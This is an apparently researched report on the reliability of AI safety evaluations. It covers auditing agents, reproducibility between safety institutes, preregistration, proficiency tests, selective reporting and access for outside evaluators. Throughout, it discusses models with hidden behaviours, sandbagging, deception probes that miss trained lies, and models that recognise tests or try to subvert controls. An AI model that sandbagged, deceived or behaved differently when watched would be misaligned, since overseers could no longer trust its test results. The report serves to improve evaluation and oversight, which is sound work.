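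These figures probably understate what the tools could do if used more skillfully. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter their internal tools' output in several stages before the agent could use it, and they expect more work to improve the results. They also suggest that more capable agents may be better at drawing good conclusions from good evidence.

The success rate in *AuditBench* does not measure the risk of false accusations, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent had ten guesses. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests this risk by having an AI auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no hidden behaviour. The auditor correctly concluded that there was nothing to find in only 8% of cases when the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, and in about half of cases with two other prompts. When it was wrong,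 it typically reported a goal of maximising user engagement, which the model had made up. A human reviewer might dismiss such a vague goal, but an automatic count would record it as a hidden objective.

### Agents that reach the requested conclusion

AI agents also disagree when they analyse ordinary data. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used agents based on four language models to run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the football records. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, but the conclusions still varied widely. In data from American election surveys, the agents disagreed about whether watching more television news was associated with a weaker or stronger link between people's ideology and their policy views.

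Bertran and colleagues also gave each agent one of five personas. Telling the agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to its conclusions, but encouraging it to search for an analysis that supported the hypothesis changed them much more. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most biased persona than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. The choice of language model also affected the conclusions.

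A separate AI auditor read the full record of each analysis, including the code, and rejected those with serious faults. It rejected 57% of the analyses from the most biased persona and 23% from the neutral one. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap between the personas but did not close it, because many of the slanted analyses were defensible on their own. A developer who writes the instructions for an auditing agent could influence its findings in the same way, and a reviewer who examined only the finished analysis might see nothing wrong. Bertran and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data.

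Agents can already do much of the work of an audit, especially work that must be repeated many times, such as comparing tools or trying hundreds of alternative analyses. The evidence that they can replace an expert's judgement is much weaker. Both *AuditBench* and the study of AI analysts used models from 2025, and newer models may investigate better. But GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, mistook the effect of its own token limit for a finding in Epoch's pilot experiment, so more capable models still need someone to check their work. Running many copies of an agent does not replace that check, because they may all miss the same errors.

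### Different questions, different settings and plain errors

Some disagreements arise because teams answer different questions. Suppose defenders get 10 red cards per 1,000 games and other players get 5, regardless of skin colour. If 60% of dark-skinned players and 40% of light-skinned players are defenders, dark-skinned players will get 8 red cards per 1,000 games and light-skinned players 7. A team that compares all players will correctly find a difference, while a team that compares players in the same position will correctly find none. In the football study, 69% of the teams adjusted for position, and the 29 teams used 21 different combinations of adjustments. The adjustments are defining settings, so the teams needed to agree on them before comparing answers.

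Teams asking the same question can also disagree because of instrument settings. In the brain-scan study, teams with smoother maps were more likely to report significant results. Teams often blur scans deliberately to reduce noise, but the amount of blur they chose did not predict their conclusions. The smoothness that mattered seems to have come from other steps, such as the correction for head movements. A report that listed only the chosen blur would have left out much of what affected the result.

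Some choices are hard to classify. Ten of the teams analysing the football data adjusted for each player's club or league. This seems a reasonable way to make the question more specific, but the records listed only the club and league at the time of data collection, while the red cards covered whole careers, so a player's red cards from Spain might count towards his current league in England. The analysts debated whether the adjustment was defensible, and the organisers asked the ten teams to repeat their analysis without it.

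One way to separate these causes is to fix the question first and then the settings. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the documented method of one of the human teams from the football study and let them make the remaining choices. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's result, so the undocumented choices made little difference. If the estimates had varied widely, the agents' choices would have shown which details the team needed to specify.

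Some differences between skilled teams' results are likely to be errors. In a brain-scan study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, seven teams' maps for two of the hypotheses were roughly the reverse of most others. Four of these teams had failed to separate the brain's response to the size of a possible gain from its response to doing the task at all. All seven had followed their usual procedures. The researchers found the problem because they had dozens of other maps of the same data, which someone reading a single team's report would not have.

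## Making a tuned measurement checkable by others

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples in gravity that Einstein's theory predicts. His detector was a large aluminium bar that should vibrate when a wave passes, and he reported about seven signals a day. Six other experiments found nothing. Feiten recounts in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Weber found fault with all six, and that some of his critics found fault with five of them.

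The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists and found a circular problem in their dispute, which he called the experimenter's regress. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth. But they could tell whether a detector was good only by checking that it gave the right answer, which depended on whether such waves were reaching the Earth. The physicists told Collins that they also judged experiments by the size of the laboratory, the prestige of the university and even the experimenter's nationality.

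AI evaluators can face the same circular problem. They need a working probe to tell whether a model is deceptive, but they need a model they know is deceptive to tell whether the probe works.

The regress does not arise when success is obvious. Collins also followed a scientist who struggled to build a new type of laser, despite having experience with such lasers and good contacts among experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, it was clear when the laser finally worked, because it could vaporise concrete. Similarly, if a model breaks into a test network, the harness was good enough, so the regress arises only when the model fails.

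### Reference models as calibration

Weber's critics tried to settle the matter by calibration, or testing an instrument on a known signal. They sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, but Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), the philosopher Allan Franklin argues that this and other checks gave physicists good reason to reject Weber's results. The critics had exchanged data and software, and had found no waves even when they analysed their own data with Weber's method. Weber had also admitted to a programming error that created false matches between his two detectors.

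Calibration works only if the artificial signal affects the instrument as the real one would. Collins argues that Weber could have held out longer by disputing that it did. One physicist objected that a pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar. Weber suggested that real waves might come in longer pulses, which his method was better at detecting, so his critics searched for long pulses too and found none. Collins denies claiming that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He and Franklin disagree about whether such checks can settle a dispute on their own, but the search for long pulses shows that physicists can at least test an objection to a calibration.

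Reference models, such as the deep linear networks with known LLCs, serve the same purpose in AI evaluation as the pulses did for the bars. Evaluators know the right answer without relying on the instrument. A method that misses a property planted in a reference model is probably unreliable, but even one that finds it may fail on a real system that differs from the reference model.

An evaluator who calibrated Goldowsky-Dill's deception probe only on lies that a prompt had requested would have trusted it, even though it did little better than guessing on lies the model had been trained to tell.

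Evaluators can test how much the difference matters by building reference models in several ways. If a method detects the hidden behaviour about equally well in all of them, it is more likely to work on a new system. But in *AuditBench*, the agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the hidden behaviour, so a detection rate from one kind of reference model is a poor guide to the rate on a commercial model.

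Another check is to use a second instrument with different weaknesses. Franklin cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's example of small dots that biologists see in cells through several kinds of microscope. It would be a remarkable coincidence if instruments that work on different principles all produced the same false pattern. In AISI's sandbagging game, both the probes and the extra training pointed to Cedar, which was sandbagging.

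### Fixing the rule before the result

A reference model helps an evaluator choose good settings, but it doesn't stop the evaluator from choosing settings that give a convenient result. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions and reports the best score. If the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt, and the scores vary independently, the best score will average about 59%.

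The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore by hand with two to five questions, tune the settings on 70–80% of the full set, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. In the example, the winning prompt would fall back to about 50% on the final set. But if that set has only 25 questions, the score's standard error is 10 points, compared with 5 if all 100 were used. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since an evaluator with thousands of questions doesn't need most of them for tuning.

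Splitting the questions doesn't stop an evaluator from running the final set repeatedly and reporting the best run. Preregistration addresses this by having evaluators commit to a plan in advance. In the Network's version, they write, review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model for testing. The timing matters because a run can take seconds, so someone who already has the model could try many settings privately and then register the ones that gave the best results. The model's developer could do this, but an outside evaluator couldn't until they received the model.

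A plan also has to allow for surprises. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol in which evaluators register their goals, design and plan, and may depart from the plan if they document and justify each change. Evaluators will need to depart from it less often if they register a rule for choosing a setting's value rather than the value itself. For an LLC estimate, the rule might be to use the largest step size at which no chain diverges. For a capability test, it might be to keep doubling the token budget until a doubling adds less than one point to the score. Both rules let the setting vary with the model but leave the evaluator no choice once the runs begin.

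The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, applies some of these ideas to elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities. Its checklist covers choosing a baseline and type of analysis, running a pilot study and keeping test data from leaking into the tuning. Researchers also share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. But AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and treats guidance on its more intuitive side as still evolving. An outsider with the checklist can confirm that a team ran a pilot study, but will find it much harder to judge whether the team tried the right prompts.

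Preregistration can't fix a bad rule either. In the earlier example of two models with known LLCs, an evaluator could preregister t = 0.1, follow the plan exactly and still rank the models wrongly.

### Reporting every defensible setting

When several settings are reasonable, an evaluator can report the results for all of them. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. A specification curve plots the results from lowest to highest and marks which choices led to each one. Zhang's comparison of twelve grading instructions was a small multiverse analysis.

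Unlike preregistration, a multiverse analysis shows when a result depends on one convenient choice. An evaluator can honestly register one wording and report one score without readers learning that another wording would have nearly tripled the score.

Averaging across defining settings, such as the token budget, would mix answers to different questions. The evaluator can instead plot a capability curve across those settings, vary the instrument settings at each point, and show the spread.

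The quality of a multiverse analysis depends on its list of defensible analyses. Suppose a strict grading rubric rates 30% of answers as harmful and a lenient one rates 10%, for an average of 20%. Adding three near-copies of the lenient rubric lowers the average to 14%, though the evaluator has learned nothing new about the model. Readers should therefore look at which choices change the result, and give little weight to the average or to the share of analyses that support a conclusion.

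Cost is another limit. Four settings with three options each make 81 combinations. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on Zero Energy, running each combination once would cost about $13,600, and running each 12 times about $163,000. Regrading stored transcripts is much cheaper, so evaluators can more easily afford to test every combination of grading choices than every combination of harness settings. Statistical models can help interpret large sets of results. In AI 800-3, NIST used them on 22 language models and three benchmarks to separate the sources of variation in scores and estimate each question's difficulty.

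### Releasing settings and logs

In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model, on the same benchmarks and compared their scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, published the results.

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, at first | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
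| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. They shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to token limits and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. After they aligned these, Singapore's score rose by more than 6 points.

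The gap on SQuAD2.0, a test of reading comprehension that includes unanswerable questions, came from different amounts of elicitation. The US institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time on detailed instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. The institutes suggest reporting the whole distribution of scores. A reader who saw only the scores could not have told that the GSM8K gap came from an error and the SQuAD2.0 gap from a difference in method.

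The institutes looked for a fault because their GSM8K results disagreed. If all three had made the same mistake, their scores would have matched and they would have had less reason to read the transcripts. Some difference in method may also have remained. The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points, which is about twice the standard error of the difference if their published margins are standard errors.

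The 2026 guidance from the International Network recommends keeping the full logs of both the tested model and the grading model. Evaluators should also record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the code and every relevant setting, and label each run as debugging, development or final. They should record the settings they tried and discarded, because a reader can't reconstruct these from the final score. Much published work falls short. Carro and colleagues cite a review in which 17 of 24 benchmarks lacked easy-to-run scripts for reproducing their results.

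*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should publish about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of the methods used, such as prompting and tools. Full credit requires a detailed description of those methods, plus the token or time limits and the sampling settings. A report must also give the uncertainty of each score and the number of runs, and either include results under different test conditions or state that no such comparison was run.

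STREAM also covers how developers interpret the scores. For full credit, they must say which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they decided this before running the test. They must also report notable disagreements about the results and how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. The time allowed could be informative, since a developer that allows two days will probably not have read many transcripts.

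A report can meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, and that nobody should use it directly to judge whether a model is safe. A skilled reader still has to look for the test's flaws, but a report that meets the criteria gives enough information to find them.

Guidance on how to run tests covers only some kinds of test. NIST's voluntary draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. The Network's document builds on it but leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave. The most detailed shared guidance is therefore for tests that a program can grade, but many of the hardest safety questions require other kinds.

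### Agreement within and between laboratories

To find out how much another competent team's result would have differed, a second team has to repeat the measurement, preferably without knowing the first team's answer. Reading the first team's logs can reveal mistakes, but it doesn't show this difference. ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, gives formulas for both repeatability, the agreement between runs in one laboratory under the same conditions, and reproducibility, the agreement between laboratories.

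Suppose scores vary between runs in one laboratory with a standard deviation of 2 points, and laboratories differ from one another with a standard deviation of 6. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result, and 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations. Two runs in one laboratory should therefore usually differ by less than

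1.96 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.5 points

A single run in a randomly chosen laboratory varies for both reasons, so its standard deviation is √(2² + 6²), or about 6.3. Runs in two different laboratories should usually differ by less than

1.96 × √2 × 6.3 ≈ 17.5 points

Two laboratories can report 45% and 58% without either having made an unusual mistake, but a 13-point gap between two runs in the same laboratory would be a clear sign that something had changed.

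More runs in one laboratory hardly help. Averaging 100 runs lowers the standard deviation of the result only from 6.3 to 6.0 points, because all 100 share whatever that laboratory does differently. Averaging one run from each of four laboratories lowers it to 3.2. An evaluator who bases the error margin only on repeated runs might report 45% plus or minus 4 points, when a margin that includes differences between laboratories is about 12 points.

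The same calculation on the institutes' scores gives a standard deviation of 3.4 points for GSM8K before debugging and 0.9 after. For SQuAD2.0 it gives 4.7. With that much spread, two institutes' scores would usually fall within only about 13 points of each other. But three institutes are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the differences follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation for SQuAD2.0 could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 30 points.

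A second team needs to measure the same quantity as the first, but if it copied everything, it would also copy the first team's faults. The two teams should therefore agree on the settings that define that quantity, such as the token budget and the number of attempts, and the second team should choose the instrument settings itself.

Keeping the repeat measurement blind is harder, because evaluators look for faults by comparing early results with published scores. The second team could make this comparison on an older model, then freeze its settings before testing the new one.

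ISO 5725 distinguishes precision (how closely results agree) from trueness (how close their average is to the true value). Comparing laboratories' results with one another tests only precision.

### Proficiency tests with hidden answers

Medical and chemical laboratories use proficiency tests to check for errors that agreement can't reveal. An organiser sends each laboratory a sample without disclosing what it contains, then scores the reported result:

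z = (reported value − correct value) / acceptable standard deviation

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 requires the laboratory to investigate. Suppose the organiser of a test for AI evaluators collects 1,000 stored answers, 200 of which contain harmful help, and sets an acceptable standard deviation of 3 points. An evaluator who reports that 22% are harmful scores 0.7, and one who reports 31% scores 3.7. The second evaluator is clearly grading too strictly, which might have gone unnoticed in ordinary work.

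The auditing games come closest to such a test for hidden behaviour, and their results suggest that regular testing could be useful. AISI's blue team, for example, would have learned that it tended to accuse harmless models. A formal test would need many more models. To show with 95% confidence that their detection rate is above 90%, an auditor would have to find the hidden behaviour in at least 29 models without missing any. The test would also need harmless models, or an auditor could pass by accusing every model.

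The institutes' joint exercises were not proficiency tests in this sense. The 2024 benchmarks included the correct answer to each question, but nobody knew what Llama-3.1 405B should score overall, so the institutes could compare their results only with one another's. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes the second exercise, which examined whether results change with the language of the test.

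The third exercise tested AI agents. The EU's AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The AI Security Institute reports that in the tests of agent safety across languages, the highest pass rate for any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in the earlier conversational tests. The models, data and topics had also changed, so the drop only suggests that agents are harder to make safe.

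Chemists know that proficiency tests are less reliable when a laboratory recognises a sample as a test and takes special care with it. The organiser can avoid this by submitting a reference model to evaluators through the usual channels, as if it were a new product. That may be difficult when evaluators expect a model from a particular company and can recognise its style. A pass also applies only to the kind of property tested, since an evaluator who reliably finds hidden flattery may still miss sandbagging.

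### Training to the test and hazardous detail

This openness could make the measurements worse. If evaluators publish their questions, developers can train models on them, deliberately or by unintentionally collecting them from the web. The Network warns that even training a system on a benchmark's format may raise its score above what it would get on unfamiliar questions. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. Its software recognised the standard test conditions and reduced emissions only during testing.

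Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the method but keeping the questions private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, with an initial focus on large models that process both images and text. Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on public and private questions of equal difficulty. A model that gets 85% on the public questions and 65% on the private ones was probably trained on the public questions or very similar ones.

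Private questions bring back some of the original problem, because outsiders can't check them for mistakes. The experts who found flaws in six physics benchmarks could do so only because they could read the questions. As a compromise, an evaluator can publish a set of questions after retiring it. Before the test, the evaluator can publish a hash of the file containing the questions and settings. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When the evaluator later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the questions and settings haven't changed.

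A more serious objection is that some details, such as a model's successful answer about a pathogen, may be dangerous to publish at any time. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold such details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. Example questions can appear with the dangerous parts blacked out, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with outside organisations, so this is a small step from existing practice. However, the public then has to trust that the independent body had the skill and time to check the details.

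Neither objection justifies withholding everything. An attacker learns little from the number of runs, the temperature, the error margins or how often the graders agreed. Methods of breaking a model's safeguards would help an attacker more, and STREAM lets developers withhold those too if they share them with an outside body. Knowing the token budget could help a developer tune a model to one test, but readers need it to interpret a low score.

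## Developers, hired auditors and government institutes as evaluators

An outside body can vouch for a developer's unpublished results only if it can find mistakes and is free to report them. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compare auditing in nine industries and describe auditors by their competence, access, resources and independence. No current evaluator has all four things needed for a measurement that depends on tuning: skill with the particular method; access to the system; enough staff, time and computing power; and no stake in the result.

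| Evaluator | Skill with the method | Access | Resources | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest for its own models | Complete | Largest | Wants to release and sell the model |
| Auditor hired by the developer | High in a few specialities | Whatever the contract allows | Small teams, often little time | Wants more work and continued access |
| Government institute | Strong in the UK, varies elsewhere | Mostly by agreement with developers | Large in the UK, much smaller in the US | Sells nothing, but has political interests |
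| Academics and unpaid non-profits | Often invented the method | Complete for open models, public versions of others | Smallest | Reputation, and sometimes beliefs about AI risk |

### Selective reporting without a false statement

Suppose a developer can release a model without extra safeguards only if it scores below 47 on a test of dangerous skills. There are 20 acceptable set-ups, and their scores vary independently around the true value of 50 with a standard deviation of 3. The model should fail. If the developer picks one set-up in advance, the model passes about 16% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the 20 set-ups gives a passing score is

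1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97%

The lowest of the 20 scores averages about 44.4, a comfortable pass. The developer could publish the lowest score without writing anything false, because an acceptable set-up produced it.

This can happen without the developer intending it. A team that looks for faults in the set-up whenever the model fails, and stops once it passes, has a 58% chance of getting a pass within five set-ups. Real set-ups share questions and code, so their scores tend to be correlated. If a factor common to all 20 set-ups accounted for half the variance, the chance of at least one pass would fall from 97% to about 65%, which is still far too high.

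A pass found by searching is also almost no evidence that the model is safe. Suppose the model is equally likely to have a true score of 44, which is safe, or 50, which is not. A pass on one set-up chosen in advance raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 84%. A pass found by searching all 20 set-ups raises it only to 51%, because the search nearly always finds a pass, even when the model is unsafe.

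The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator who expects danger. With a true score of 44, at least one of the 20 set-ups will give a score above the limit 97% of the time. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties can influence which result an evaluator believes, even without a financial stake, but they don't show that the evaluator's results are wrong.

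### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually direct evidence of what happens when auditors depend on the companies they audit. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire and pay an auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on the two-year experiment, which covered 473 plants and is reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

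Under the existing rules, which looked strict, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements.

For about half the plants, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as judged by these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

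In the plants that kept the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% exceeded it in back-checks. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

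Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The engineers who did the back-checks measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology, so a large discrepancy pointed to a false reading. But an AI evaluator who honestly reported the lowest of 20 scores would pass such a check, because the same set-up would give roughly the same score again. A back-check would catch this selection only if the second team chose its own instrument settings, as in a blind repeat.

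### Assessments that developers arrange

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, regards outside assessment as a complement to internal testing. It argues mainly that internal teams understand their own systems deeply, while few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work on them. In its view, outsiders help most where the developer lacks expertise or data, for example in classified fields.

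The Forum says that assessors can confirm a developer's results by repeating or reviewing its tests, check the results' robustness with their own methods, or supplement the developer's staff by designing tests for internal use. These roles offer very different levels of protection against selective reporting. In the example with 20 set-ups, an assessor who repeated the developer's chosen test would get about 44 again and confirm the pass. An assessor who picked another set-up at random would fail the model about 84% of the time. An expert who designed the original test might have done useful work but would not be checking the result.

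Repeating a test is still useful because, according to the Forum, it often exposes coding mistakes or shows that slightly rewording the prompt changes the score. The Forum also wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, which protects trade secrets. But if the developer decides what is necessary, it can easily leave out the record of set-ups it tried and abandoned, which is what an assessor most needs to detect selective reporting.

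Confidence in these arrangements is limited outside the industry. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

### AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for audits that rely much less on what the developer chooses to share. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

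| Level | Length | Access | Problems it can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | The model through an interface, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, internal documents and staff interviews | Carelessness, and selective use of favourable results | $1 million or more |
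| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1.

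An AAL-1 audit offers little protection against bad tuning. Brundage and colleagues state that it cannot detect abilities that only sophisticated elicitation reveals, and that its auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the internal evaluations and reads the records of how staff made decisions, and is therefore more likely to find a set-up that was discarded.

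An auditor with deep access to one model can still be misled. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers maintain many versions, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor might measure the best-behaved version correctly but learn little about the riskiest one. Even for a single version, the result can become outdated if the developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit.

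Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit if developers bought more audits. The Frontier Model Forum's members would have to pay for those audits and give the auditors access to their systems. These interests make it unsurprising that the two groups disagree about how much access is necessary, but they don't show that either group's arguments are wrong.

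### Access and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels, which largely determine the measurements an outsider can make.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Examples of measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning | Capability scores, attack success rates |
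| Grey-box | Also see token probabilities and some activations, and train the model on chosen data | Probes, SAEs, training to reveal sandbagging |
| White-box | Also change activations, use gradients and choose the training loss | LLC estimates, suppressing an SAE latent |

Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, so they can't run most tests of a commercial model's internals. More access also improves tests of behaviour. Token probabilities give a more precise estimate from fewer runs, and the model's written reasoning can show whether it failed a task or declined to try. But the same information could help someone reconstruct parts of the model or break its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can usually manage this risk, for instance by keeping the parameters on their own servers and limiting what each evaluator can see.

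Time is often just as scarce. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't build a harness for the model, adapt their methods or repeat failed tests. They mostly run the tests they already have, with settings they tuned on older models. However, giving evaluators more time can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime.

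Several developers have recently promised much deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators need expertise, including in how evaluations go wrong, and should not hold equity in the company they assess.

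Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar project at OpenAI, with narrower access. Six Apollo staff will spend four months there studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. If they work full-time, that is about 3,800 hours, or 16 times as many as AISI's blue team had for finding the sandbagging models. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publish the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what the team could not check.

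OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for this first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

Evaluators who work inside the company developing a model can study it before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. It adds that models may recognise when they are being tested, and that some of the worst risks arise while only the developer's staff are using the model.

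Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) cautions against assuming that giving evaluators access will produce useful results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

### OpenAI's guidance to evaluators

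An evaluator with little time can save much of it by asking the developer how to get the best performance from the model. OpenAI gives evaluators specific advice on elicitation. It also asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding harness, because many users rely on it.

This should reduce the risk of mistaking a poor set-up for a weak model, since the harness can change a score substantially. A developer's tools can also help evaluators find faults. For example, AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards using a harness it had built with Codex.

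However, OpenAI's advice makes evaluators depend on the company they are evaluating. High scores help OpenAI advertise a model, but a high score for hacking could oblige it to add costly safeguards. Evaluators can't easily tell whether OpenAI has shared everything it knows. Even sincere advice could be incomplete if the staff who wrote it had never tried to draw out the ability being tested.

A baseline in Codex helps to detect some of these problems. Suppose a model scores 45% in Codex. If it scores 30% in the evaluator's own harness, that harness needs work. If it scores 60% there, the baseline understated the model's ability. But if the evaluator built its harness on OpenAI's advice and also gets 45%, the agreement means little, because both set-ups may lack the same technique. The evaluator could measure how much the advice contributed by recording one score before reading it and another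 afterwards.

Evaluators can also ask the developer to put its own findings in writing. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A statement of the highest internal score, with the set-up that produced it, would be more useful. A developer can leave an awkward result out of its advice without lying, but leaving it out of such a statement would make the statement false, and a later audit or a whistleblower might expose that.

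Evaluators may also need to keep secrets from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a conflict in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator needs to know exactly which version of the model it is testing, while the developer may want to see the questions. Questions sent to a model on the developer's servers could also end up in its training data. Hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other might help. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have taken part in tests of such a system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

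### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't depend on fees from developers, and its staff can hold security clearances. Stein and colleagues cite these advantages in arguing that governments should be directly involved in some AI audits. In the nine industries they studied, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where risks were severe or uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive, as in aviation safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Private auditors did more where there were many similar products to check, such as radio devices.

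One paper concludes that public bodies should take part directly in AI evaluations that concern critical risks and require grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors could handle standard benchmarks and most audits of governance and security, under public supervision. A jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff, many of them technical specialists. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices itself, specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams.

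The evidence for this division of labour is limited. Stein and colleagues describe who audits what in each industry, but acknowledge that they don't measure which arrangements work best. Some of their indicators are crude; for example, they use the number of news search results to measure public concern. Their staffing estimate assumes an American industry with revenue of $25 billion, a 2024 figure.

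Few governments have capacity close to that of the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues say the institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and that its American counterpart has substantially fewer resources. The UK institute's work on token budgets and sandbagging shows what a government can do with enough skilled people. The institute still made a configuration error in Zero Energy that gave the models extra access, but it disclosed the error, which a company selling the tested model might have found harder to do.

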